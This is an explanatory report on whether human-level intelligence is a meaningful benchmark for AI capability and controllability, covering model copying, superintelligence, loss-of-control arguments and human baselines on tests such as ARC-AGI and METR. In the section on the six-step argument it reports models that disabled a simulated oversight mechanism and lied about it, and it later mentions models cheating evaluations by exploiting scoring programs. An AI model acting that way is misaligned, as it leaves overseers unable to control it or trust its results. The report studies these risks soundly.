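# Human intelligence as a benchmark for the power and controllability of AI systems

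## The comparison with human intelligence and the argument against it

Researchers, companies and governments commonly describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems as below, at or above "human level". They use this comparison to judge how much a system could do in the world and whether people could keep control of it.

The fact that an AI system runs computer networks exactly as well as a competent network engineer does not by itself show how dangerous the system is or whether anyone could stop it. A human engineer works some forty hours a week, in one place, at about the pace of the colleagues who check the work. An employer who wants a second engineer of the same quality has to find or train another person. These limits come from being human rather than from the engineer's level of skill, so a machine of equal skill need not share them. Several writers on AI risk conclude that the comparison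 is misleading because it understates what the machine can do, while their critics agree that it is misleading but think it understates what people can do.

### The terms of the comparison

A claim that a system is human-level has a definite meaning only if it states which people, which tasks and which conditions. "As good as newly qualified lawyers on the written bar examination, in the same time and without notes" states all three, while "as intelligent as a human" states only that the comparison is with people. The physicist Aguirre (2025) objects to the unqualified phrase for this reason in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building machines that surpass people across the board. He adds that it does not account for the abilities in which machines are already ahead.

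Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, such as analysing data, writing or programming. Definitions differ on which people and which tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis by more than 100 experts, defines AGI as equalling or surpassing humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Aguirre requires a system to combine autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), each at or above the level of the most capable people. A system that could do any office job but needed a person to approve every move might meet the report's definition, but it would lack the autonomy that Aguirre requires.

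The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in his 2014 book of that name as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

Capability, which is easily confused with power, is what a system can do on a task when given the means. Power is the ability to change the world as one intends, against opposition if necessary, and it depends on resources, access and allies as well as capability. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that, unlike a customer service chatbot, a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to create new computing resources or send its own stored data elsewhere. The same underlying model could run both.

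Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A chatbot that threatens a user does not meet this definition, because the operator can still correct it or switch it off. They separate this from "passive" loss of control, in which people might gradually hand over important decisions by relying too much on AI, and leave the passive kind out of their analysis. Expert opinion on the remaining scenarios ranges from considering them implausible to seeing a serious danger of human extinction.

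### A trained model as a stored file

Almost all prominent AI systems today use neural networks. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, so that the network scores better on its training tasks. Aguirre puts the number of weights in the billions or trillions. At the end of training, the developer has a file containing the weights. To run a language model, an operator loads this file onto computer chips and supplies some text. The model processes and generates text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The chips use the weights and the text so far to calculate which token is likely to come next, add one, and repeat the calculation with the longer text. Running the model does not use up the file and ordinarily does not change it.

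An operator can load the same model file onto a thousand sets of chips and run all the copies at once. The copies start with identical skills and differ only in the text, tools and instructions that each receives. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, but the developer pays for the training once. Each further copy costs only the chips and electricity it uses, whereas the cost of training a person recurs with each new person. Running many copies is ordinary commercial practice. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems have 700 million or more weekly users, which no single copy could serve. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run copies, and the developer cannot recall the file.

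### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom distinguished three ways in which a system could greatly exceed human performance.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. At a hundred times human speed, it would do a year's work of 2,000 hours in twenty hours.

A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds organised so that together they far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general fields.

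Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly more intelligent. People outperform chimpanzees largely through abilities that chimpanzees lack or have only to a small degree, such as language and long-term planning. A quality superintelligence might outperform people in a similar way.

Only quality superintelligence requires a mind cleverer than a person's. A speed superintelligence has human abilities but works faster, and the members of a collective superintelligence may each be quite ordinary. A system built entirely from human-level parts could therefore, in principle, meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Anyone who thinks of superintelligence as a separate stage, far above human level in cleverness, will overlook this possibility.

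The standard for the collective form is demanding, however, because existing cognitive systems include universities, companies and the scientific community as a whole. A thousand copies that outperform any single person do not qualify unless they also far outperform these organisations.

### The argument in six steps

Aguirre gives a compact version of the argument against the human benchmark. Artificial systems, he writes, could operate hundreds of times faster than people, keep vastly more information in view at once, and form groups larger and more effective than any group of humans. They could then take the place of companies or nations as well as individuals. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, have put forward versions of their own. With its steps separated, the argument runs as follows:

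1. An AI system matches competent people in the skills that matter for some important kind of work.
2. It does that work faster than they do.
3. Its operator, or anyone else who holds the file, can run many copies of it at once.
4. The work of the copies combines, so that together they achieve far more than one copy could.
5. Cognitive work in such quantity becomes power.
6. People cannot supervise the work: neither they nor tools they trust can check it well enough to correct or stop the system in time.

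The conclusion is that human-level intelligence is neither a safe level for AI nor a natural limit on it. The claim about safety depends on all six steps. If they hold, a system no more intelligent than a competent professional could already be beyond control, and anyone who waited for signs of superhuman intelligence would act too late. Aguirre's claim that human intelligence is not a ceiling does not depend on all six, and he points out that machines already play chess and Go better than any person. Even if skill stopped improving at the human level, steps 2 to 4 would allow the total amount of work done by AI to keep growing with the supply of chips.

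The third step is already true of software. The second is nearly as certain for work that consists of producing text, since models write faster than people do. It is less certain for whole jobs. An engineer, for example, may have to wait for a delivery, a test result or another person's decision, and a faster model does not shorten these waits.

Step 1 is disputed. In the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer in their subtitle that "the evidence is clear". Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged". On evidence up to December 2025, leading systems answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from basic errors in long tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the picture of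 intelligence as a single line along which machines advance towards people and then past them. They expect this kind of unevenness, with AI superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others.

Their view is a stronger objection to the term "human-level" than to the argument. Step 1 requires a system to match humans only in the skills that matter for the work. A system might break into computers as well as a professional and still fail at tasks that a child finds easy. Those failures would be reassuring only if breaking in depended on the same tasks. Uneven ability still makes Step 1 harder to establish, because a long piece of work usually requires many skills, and weakness in one can ruin the result.

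On step 4, simple arithmetic gives a ceiling on output. If *N* copies each work *s* times as fast as a person, they put in *N* × *s* hours of work per hour. A thousand copies at ten times human speed put in 10,000 hours of work per hour. They may achieve less than 10,000 people would in that hour, if they duplicate one another's efforts, wait for one another's results or make the same mistakes.

Step 5 moves from cognitive work to effects in the world. Much of what gives people power, such as money, legal authority, physical force and the trust of others, is not cognitive work, so a system would have to acquire these things or persuade people to use them on its behalf. Its effects also depend on its access. Bengio and colleagues name three relevant features of a system's setting: how critical the surrounding systems are, which channels it can act through, and which actions it is authorized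 to take. People choose all three, at least at the start. But Bengio and colleagues also warn that competition pushes companies to spend less on safeguards such as limited permissions.

The experts whom Bengio and colleagues survey disagree about step 6. Some hold that monitoring will identify dangerous behaviour and prevent it. Laboratory results count against this view. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when confronted. This is evidence that models can do this when heavily prompted, but it gives little indication of how often a model would do so unprompted, or whether it would succeed against supervisors who expected it.

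The argument is also incomplete as a prediction of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. The six steps cover capability and, in part, opportunity, but not whether a system would act against the wishes of the people responsible for it. A person could accept every step and still think loss of control unlikely because they expect developers to build systems that do as their operators intend. They would then be relying for safety on the system's propensities rather than on its being only as clever as a human.

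### The opposing position

Critics of the six-step argument start with the nature of human intelligence. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), a linguist and a biologist at the University of Western Australia, argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, and does not operate mainly in isolated individuals. Scientific discovery, for example, relies on shared methods, peer review and institutions, and on a language that people have refined over thousands of years. Studies of collective intelligence show that groups can outperform even their most capable members when they have diverse perspectives and communicate and coordinate well. On this view, comparing a machine with one person taking an exam is a category error, because the exam leaves out most of what makes people effective.

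People have also long used tools such as writing, instruments, libraries and computers to help them think, and they can now use AI. An engineer at work has colleagues, manuals, monitoring software and a telephone. Removing all of these makes a test tidier, but people rarely work without them.

This position bears on several steps of the argument. At step 1, a system that matches an unaided individual does not yet match that person at work, let alone the firm that employs her. At step 5, copies without bodies depend on people or machines to build, carry and repair things, and can lose that help. A system that sought power would also face states, companies and millions of people using AI systems of their own. At step 6, institutions can supervise the copies through audits, divided responsibilities and automatic checks, much as they supervise organisations whose work no single official could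 read. If human civilisation is the right comparison, a system at the level of one person falls very far short of it, and the alarm about human-level machines comes much too early.

Defenders of the argument can accept much of this. They too think that one unaided person is the wrong yardstick, and Bostrom already measures his collective form of superintelligence against existing human organisations. AI systems can also use tools, as people do. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger write that AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate. That description fits a chatbot answering a single question better than it fits the AI agents Bengio and colleagues describe, which use software tools, take actions on the web and delegate tasks to other agents.

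The objection is stronger on variety. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger note that ten languages account for around 80% of online content, although people speak more than 7,000, so a model learns from a narrow slice of humanity. Eight billion people have experience of very different surroundings, while copies of one model share the same weights and therefore the same gaps. An operator can give the copies different roles, documents and tools, but a thousand of them still may not disagree as usefully as a thousand people would.

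## What "human-level" measures

People are hard to use as a benchmark because their abilities vary. On almost any test, some do well and others fail, so "human-level" can refer to a wide range of scores. Anyone comparing an AI system with people has to specify the people, the tasks, the conditions (such as tools and time), and the success rate that counts as a match.

Company definitions of AGI leave open which humans the AI is compared with. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares three definitions. OpenAI's refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Google's to AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Microsoft describes a common view of AGI as AI that matches human performance at all tasks. Fletcher and Khan point out that "humans" in each case could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random or an average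 over all humanity. These readings set very different standards. Nobody is the best in the world at everything, so a machine that matched the best person at each task would be more capable than any individual alive.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological skills, asks developers to report how many people a human score is based on, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also asks for any differences between the test given to people and the one given to the AI system. Many published comparisons don't meet this standard. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found small samples of people who were easy to recruit, different questions for people and machines, and no statement of uncertainty.

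### Five human scores on one test

ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much these choices affect the human score. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported two human scores next to the machines' scores: 60% for the average test-taker, and 100% for a panel, because at least two of its members had solved each puzzle. Both people and machines had two attempts.

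*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 407 people in 90-minute sessions, with 13,405 recorded attempts at single grids. Participants received $115 to $150 plus $5 for each puzzle solved. Any look at a puzzle longer than five seconds counted as an attempt, so some failures may be puzzles that people glanced at and skipped. The final test contains only puzzles that at least two people solved. This testing yields five different human scores, depending on what one counts.

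| What the score counts | Human score |
|---|---|
| Average test-taker, as ARC Prize reported at the launch | 60% |
| All attempts at single grids, including puzzles that the researchers later dropped | 62% |
| Attempts at single grids in the final puzzles | 66% |
| Attempts at the final puzzles, grouped by puzzle | 75% |
| Final puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 68.8% by February 2026, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on these puzzles. That is above three of the human scores and below the other two. The survey itself uses more than one of these human scores. Its comparison table puts human performance at 100%, about 31 points above Opus 4.6, while its text gives 60% for the average individual, about 9 points below the model.

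The 100% is a group's score, which can be much higher than any member's. If ten people each have an independent 60% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two of them solve it is 99.8%. A like-for-like comparison would credit machines with every puzzle that at least two of ten different systems solved. The figure does show that some people without special training can solve each puzzle, so nobody can explain a machine's failure by saying that the puzzle is unsolvable.

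Other tests show similar gaps. *H-ARC* (LeGris et al., 2024) gave each puzzle of the original ARC test to ten people recruited online, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. ARC Prize puts the average person's score on that test at 64.2%. On *ARCANA* (2026), a test of analogies, people averaged 69%, while 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two people. One of its tasks depends on Kepler's second law of planetary motion, which only one of the six people who saw it knew. A human score on a reasoning test can therefore depend partly on what the participants learned at school.

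The next version of the ARC test, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), scores machines against a human baseline. It replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, and it counts the moves a machine makes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the machine takes *a* moves, the machine scores (*h*/*a*)², with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. Taking twice as many moves as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%.

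ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's number of moves as the baseline. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a lucky early choice could set that number, so the foundation switched to the median player. Together with a change to the cap, this raised scores by only about half a percentage point. Leaving out the people who fail has a larger effect, since only those who complete a level have a number of moves to compare. ARC Prize lists 342 human plays of its 25 public games, and players finished the whole game in 145 of them, or 42%. The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which is true in the sense that at least two people finished each one. But a machine would have to finish every game to get a perfect score, and most of these human plays ended before the game was finished.

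Tools matter at least as much as the choice of people. A harness is software around a model that supplies it with instructions, memory or a strategy, for example. In one of the games, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had written for games of this kind. In another game it scored 0.0% either way. At the launch, ARC Prize kept such harnesses off its official ranking because scores achieved with them reflect their designers' intelligence as well as the model's. That rule makes sense for a test of general intelligence but would be wrong for judging danger, because anyone who wants to use a model for serious work, or for an attack, can write a harness first.

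### Human working time as a ruler

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, measures how hard a task is by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It then finds the length of task that a model can manage, which is called the model's time horizon. Most of the tasks involve software.

The method, set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with the people. METR pays experts to attempt the tasks and times them. In its original study the experts had up to eight hours, and METR took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If one person finished in two hours and another in eight, the task counted as a four-hour task, however many others had given up. METR then has each model attempt the tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the chance of success for each length of task. One way to write the curve is:

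*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

*P* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%, and it is always shorter than the 50% horizon. If *k* is 1, it is a quarter as long, so a model with a 50% horizon of twelve hours would have an 80% horizon of three hours and a 90% horizon of an hour and twenty minutes. An employer who can easily check the work and discard the failures might care about the 50% figure, but one who cannot would need a much higher success rate and so could use the model only on much shorter tasks.

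*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time horizons for successive models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 (March 2023) reached 4 minutes, OpenAI's o1 (end of 2024) 40 minutes, GPT-5 (August 2025) 3 hours, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) 12 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. These figures measure how long the tasks take a human, not how long the model works. A model fails half the tasks at its horizon length, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean it can replace a person for a day and a half of work.

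METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model usually solves and tasks it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few tasks left to set an upper bound. Its 95% confidence interval for the model's estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours.

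Adding longer tasks takes a lot of human time, because people have to do them first. One timing for a fifty-hour task takes more than a week of full-time work, and several people have to succeed before the average is reliable. Evaluators therefore have few measured human times for long tasks and rely more on estimates. Models also sometimes cheat, passing a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, and evaluators must decide whether to count that run as a failure, count it as a success or drop it. When only a handful of long tasks determine the end of the curve, each such decision can change the horizon a lot.

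Even well below 16 hours, the values depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and test software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The same proportional increase in human time also doesn't always add the same difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found almost no rise in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes and a nearly linear rise elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

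Critics doubt that the tasks represent real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived and says that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. METR acknowledges that a program can score every task automatically, that none involves working with or against other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real research work are far shorter. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. These criticisms don't make METR's measurements false, but it is a mistake to use a model's horizon on tidy tasks to predict its horizon on untidy work, which can be much shorter.

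### Uneven skills

METR has since begun to measure some of the work that its earlier tasks left out. In November 2026, it published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. When METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

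One explanation is how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. In its paper on the games, the ARC Prize Foundation similarly argues that current models can automate a field when their training covers the necessary knowledge and the field provides an exact check on answers. It predicts that automation will follow investment in data and checks. If this is right, a model's strengths need not match what people find easy.

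A single score hides how a system's abilities vary across skills. Two systems could both score 70% on a broad test, one mediocre at everything and the other excellent at code but very poor at planning, and they would need very different precautions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale. An alternative is to use a separate scale for each kind of skill and mark human performance on each one.

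### Scales for the whole human population

Romero and colleagues are trying to build such a set of scales. They build on *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which rates each test question on how much it requires each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, attention, or knowledge of the natural sciences. The ratings run from 0 to 5 and higher. If a system usually answers correctly when a question demands level 3 in logical reasoning but usually fails at level 4, its level in logical reasoning is between 3 and 4. A system's levels on all 18 scales make up its profile, and researchers can compare profiles even when they come from tests with no questions in common.

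A level 3 in attention and a level 3 in knowledge are not automatically comparable, however. Romero and colleagues want each level to correspond to a share of the world's population. They proceed as follows:

1. They collect questions for which the success rates of real people are known. The sources are the school studies PISA and TIMSS, an open set of intelligence-test items called ICAR, the reasoning test of the UK Biobank health study, and ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions for testing language models.
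2. A language model rates what each question demands, following written rules.
3. A language model estimates what share of all living people would answer the question correctly, given who took the original test and how they did.
4. The researchers turn that share, *p*, into a level *L* = −log_B(*p*), where *B* is the factor by which the share of successful people falls with each step up.
5. They check the language models' estimates against groups whose results are known.

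One PISA question gives a formula relating a walker's step length to the number of steps per minute and asks for his speed. Nineteen percent of the 15-year-olds who took it answered correctly. The language model has to adjust this figure for people of every age and state of health, including those who never went to school and those who have forgotten what they learned there. On a scale with base 10, the question has level 1 if the model estimates 10% and level 2 if it estimates 1%.

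The original scales assumed that each step up cuts the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 10. Romero and colleagues found that the factor varies widely. It was about 32 for volume (which reflects how long a task takes to read and complete), about 17 for attention, about 5 for knowledge and only about 1.3 for spatial reasoning, so a high level in spatial reasoning excludes few people. Without a correction, a machine at the same nominal level on two scales could outperform nearly everyone on one and hardly anyone on the other. Romero and colleagues report that, once the scales are comparable, current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

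The third step is the weak point. Nobody has tested the whole world, so the researchers checked whether language models could predict the results of a full sample from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On ICAR, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for simply reusing the subgroup's results. On TIMSS, the models' estimates correlated at 0.5 to 0.7 with the true success rates, while the unadjusted results of single countries reached 0.83, so the adjustment made the ranking of questions by difficulty less accurate.

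The method also worked better in some countries than in others. The correlation was about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02 in one that included Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. The method is therefore least dependable outside the English-speaking West, where most of the people it is supposed to represent live. Some of the scales also rest on few difficult questions. The scale for understanding other minds had a negative slope, as if harder questions were easier, and Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples.

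Even a perfect world average would be an odd standard for some purposes, because it includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues note that an AI system may match this average more easily than it matches educated, healthy adults. They use the world's population only to set the units of their scale. Researchers can then place nurses, network engineers or 15-year-olds on the scale and compare an AI system with whichever group is relevant.

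### Is the phrase meaningless or only incomplete?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" cannot define AGI because it is not a formal property of a system. In his framework, anyone claiming that a system is an AGI must specify four things: a family of tasks, a distribution that says how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of computing power, memory, time and tools. He holds that if any of these is missing, the claim is undefined rather than false.

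He gives two reasons why "human-level" fails as a benchmark. First, people differ by culture, education and access to tools, so there is no fixed human to compare with and no agreed list of tasks or resources. Second, he argues that even with a fixed human, human competence is not general in any formal sense. People adapted to a narrow range of tasks, and they fail at some tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic.

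The first reason shows only that the phrase is incomplete. "Scores above the average of these 407 volunteers on these puzzles, with two attempts each" includes nearly everything Majumdar asks for, and anyone can check it. The second reason counts against inferring, as people often do, that a system "as good as a person" is "able to do anything", but neither reason counts against comparing systems with people.

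Majumdar also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI, if the change brings in tasks at which the system fails badly. This matters much more for yes-or-no verdicts than for scores. If performance on each task runs from 0 to 1, shifting 1% of the weight from some tasks to others changes the average by at most one percentage point. A system at 90.5% could drop below a pass mark of 90%, but its score would be nearly as high as before.

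His last result is that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case. He derives it partly from the reasoning behind Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The same limit applies to ordinary software, and it doesn't prevent us from gathering evidence about a particular system on particular tasks.

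### Yardsticks without people

If people are such an awkward reference, one could try to leave them out. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in 2007 with a measure they called universal intelligence. Fletcher and Khan describe it as a rare attempt at formal precision in a field that relies heavily on metaphor. The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. Each μ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every environment a computer program could produce.

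K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) therefore gives simple environments more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. An agent scores highly if it does well across many environments, especially simple ones.

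The measure makes no reference to people, but nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language chosen for measuring length, and the formula ignores how much computing power the agent uses. The most serious problem for this report is that the measure has lost its connection with anything people worry about. A hospital or a company's computer network would take an enormously long program to describe, so success there would add almost nothing to the total. Legg and Hutter still had to choose which tasks matter, and they did so through a single rule that favours simple environments.

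Hector Zenil and colleagues built a test on related mathematics and published it in *Nature Communications* in 2026. It gives a system sequences of digits and checks whether the system can continue them and find a short program that generates them. A program much shorter than the sequence must use a rule in the digits rather than just print them. In an earlier version of the paper, posted in March 2025, newer language models were not reliably better than older ones, and the researchers' own method beat them on short binary sequences. That method rests on the same theory as the test, which makes its success less surprising, and the models tested in that version are now old.

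Such a test can keep producing new questions, which makes memorised answers less useful, and it can measure performance above the best human score. But finding short programs for sequences is only a small part of what a system might do. A model's score would not show whether it could break into a bank, for example.

### Is human intelligence general?

In December 2025 two leading researchers disagreed in public about whether people are a suitable model of generality. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. Humans are good at dealing with the physical world and with one another, and bad at chess compared with machines. In his view, they seem general to themselves because they are unaware of the problems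 they cannot conceive of.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that brains can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards both brains and today's large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. He pointed out that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent chess, science and the airliner.

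LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words, and that efficiency matters as well as what is possible in principle. A trained person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but would be hopelessly slow at most problems. He also noted that the optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 ways to sort all possible signals into "yes" and "no". A brain with 10^14 connections, each described by 32 bits, could realise at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10^15 of them, a vanishingly small fraction.

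The calculation is correct, but it applies equally to every computer that anyone could build. Almost all of those ways of sorting signals follow no pattern and would serve no purpose in an organism or a machine. The calculation therefore shows that every finite mind is specialised, but not that people are more specialised than machines. Hassabis's sense of "general" is too broad to separate an able mind from a poor one, because a cheap laptop with enough memory can also compute anything computable.

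The two men agree that finite systems must specialise. Evolution and upbringing fitted people to some tasks, while training fits AI systems to others. A human score is an informative benchmark for tasks that suit both. Matching people may be a very low bar at tasks for which nothing in their past prepared them, such as large-scale arithmetic.

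## Whether human ability is a natural limit

If training suits machines to different tasks from the ones people are suited to, a machine need not stop improving at human level. It might still slow down there, because developers train AI systems largely on human work, or because people already do some tasks about as well as they can be done. How long a system stays near human level depends on how widely people differ in ability and on how much the best human performance can be improved on.

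### How wide the human range is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* that everyday life gives a misleading picture of intelligence. People deal only with other people, so they imagine a scale that runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. On a scale that also includes mice, chimpanzees and possible machines, Yudkowsky puts the two at almost the same point, with most of the scale above them. He reasons that their brains share the same design, with a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that they differ from each other at most by minor genetic adjustments, while both differ far more from a chimpanzee.

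If the difficulty of building AI follows the same scale, a machine that took decades to reach the level of a dull person could overtake the most brilliant one almost at once. In his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander gives the example that AI might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. People would then not have a long period in which to learn to supervise moderately clever machines.

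In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, rejects the inference. She accepts that human brains are very similar, but compares them to a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because they have a broken fuel tank. A mechanic could fix one in an afternoon, since it already contains nearly all the design of a fast car. Someone building a first car from nothing, who has just got it to crawl, may be two centuries away from the same top speed. Similarly, harmful mutations could make one brain work much worse than another of the same design. A machine that performs as well as the worse brain does not contain that design, so its developers may still have most of the work left to do.

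People differ enormously, at least in their results. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. It also cites a 1957 study of laboratories in which the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. Both examples include only people who were good enough to enter the field. AI Impacts adds that these gaps may owe as much to learning or non-cognitive skills as to general ability.

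The history of machines that have gone from poor to excellent performance is better evidence of how much work that improvement takes developers than Yudkowsky's comparison of designs or AI Impacts' comparison of results. Neither comparison measures that work.

### How long machines took to cross it

AI Impacts has published a series of studies titled *Time for AI to cross the human performance range*, each on one task. The study of chess (2020) uses Elo ratings, which players earn by winning games. A beginner is rated about 800, an average player about 1500, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. A program was playing at about 800 in 1957. In 1997, the program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but winning one match does not prove a higher rating. AI Impacts therefore dates the end of the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka reached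 2902. Programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the highest human rating.

Programs passed through the range of human ability much faster in image recognition. In the 2020 study of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a person or program may make five guesses at what each picture shows. Five untrained people had a median error rate of 19%. A program first beat that in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3%, and in 2015 another reached 4.5%, slightly better than the 5.1% of the best trained person on record.

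The series also includes studies of the board game Go (Grace, 2020), the video game StarCraft (Korzekwa, 2020), English draughts (2020), and diabetic retinopathy (2018), an eye disease that doctors diagnose from images of the back of the eye.

| Task | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the world champion, 1994 | about 38 |
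| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the top-ranked player, 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | about 20 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert | Expert | about 10 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

None of these crossings took a day, and most took decades, which counts against Yudkowsky's picture. But three years is a short time for most institutions, so the figures don't support a rule that machines always stay at human level for long either.

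The durations are also a poor measure of how wide the human range is. They depend on how fast a field was moving, and AI systems had far more computing power during the later crossings. The human end points also differ between tasks. Millions of people play chess and some devote their lives to it, whereas hardly anyone practises sorting photographs into a thousand categories, so the best human score on ImageNet is probably well below what people could achieve. In diabetic retinopathy, the ten years cover only the last part of the progress to expert level. Four of the six tasks are games, and AI Impacts warns that slow crossings may be less common elsewhere.

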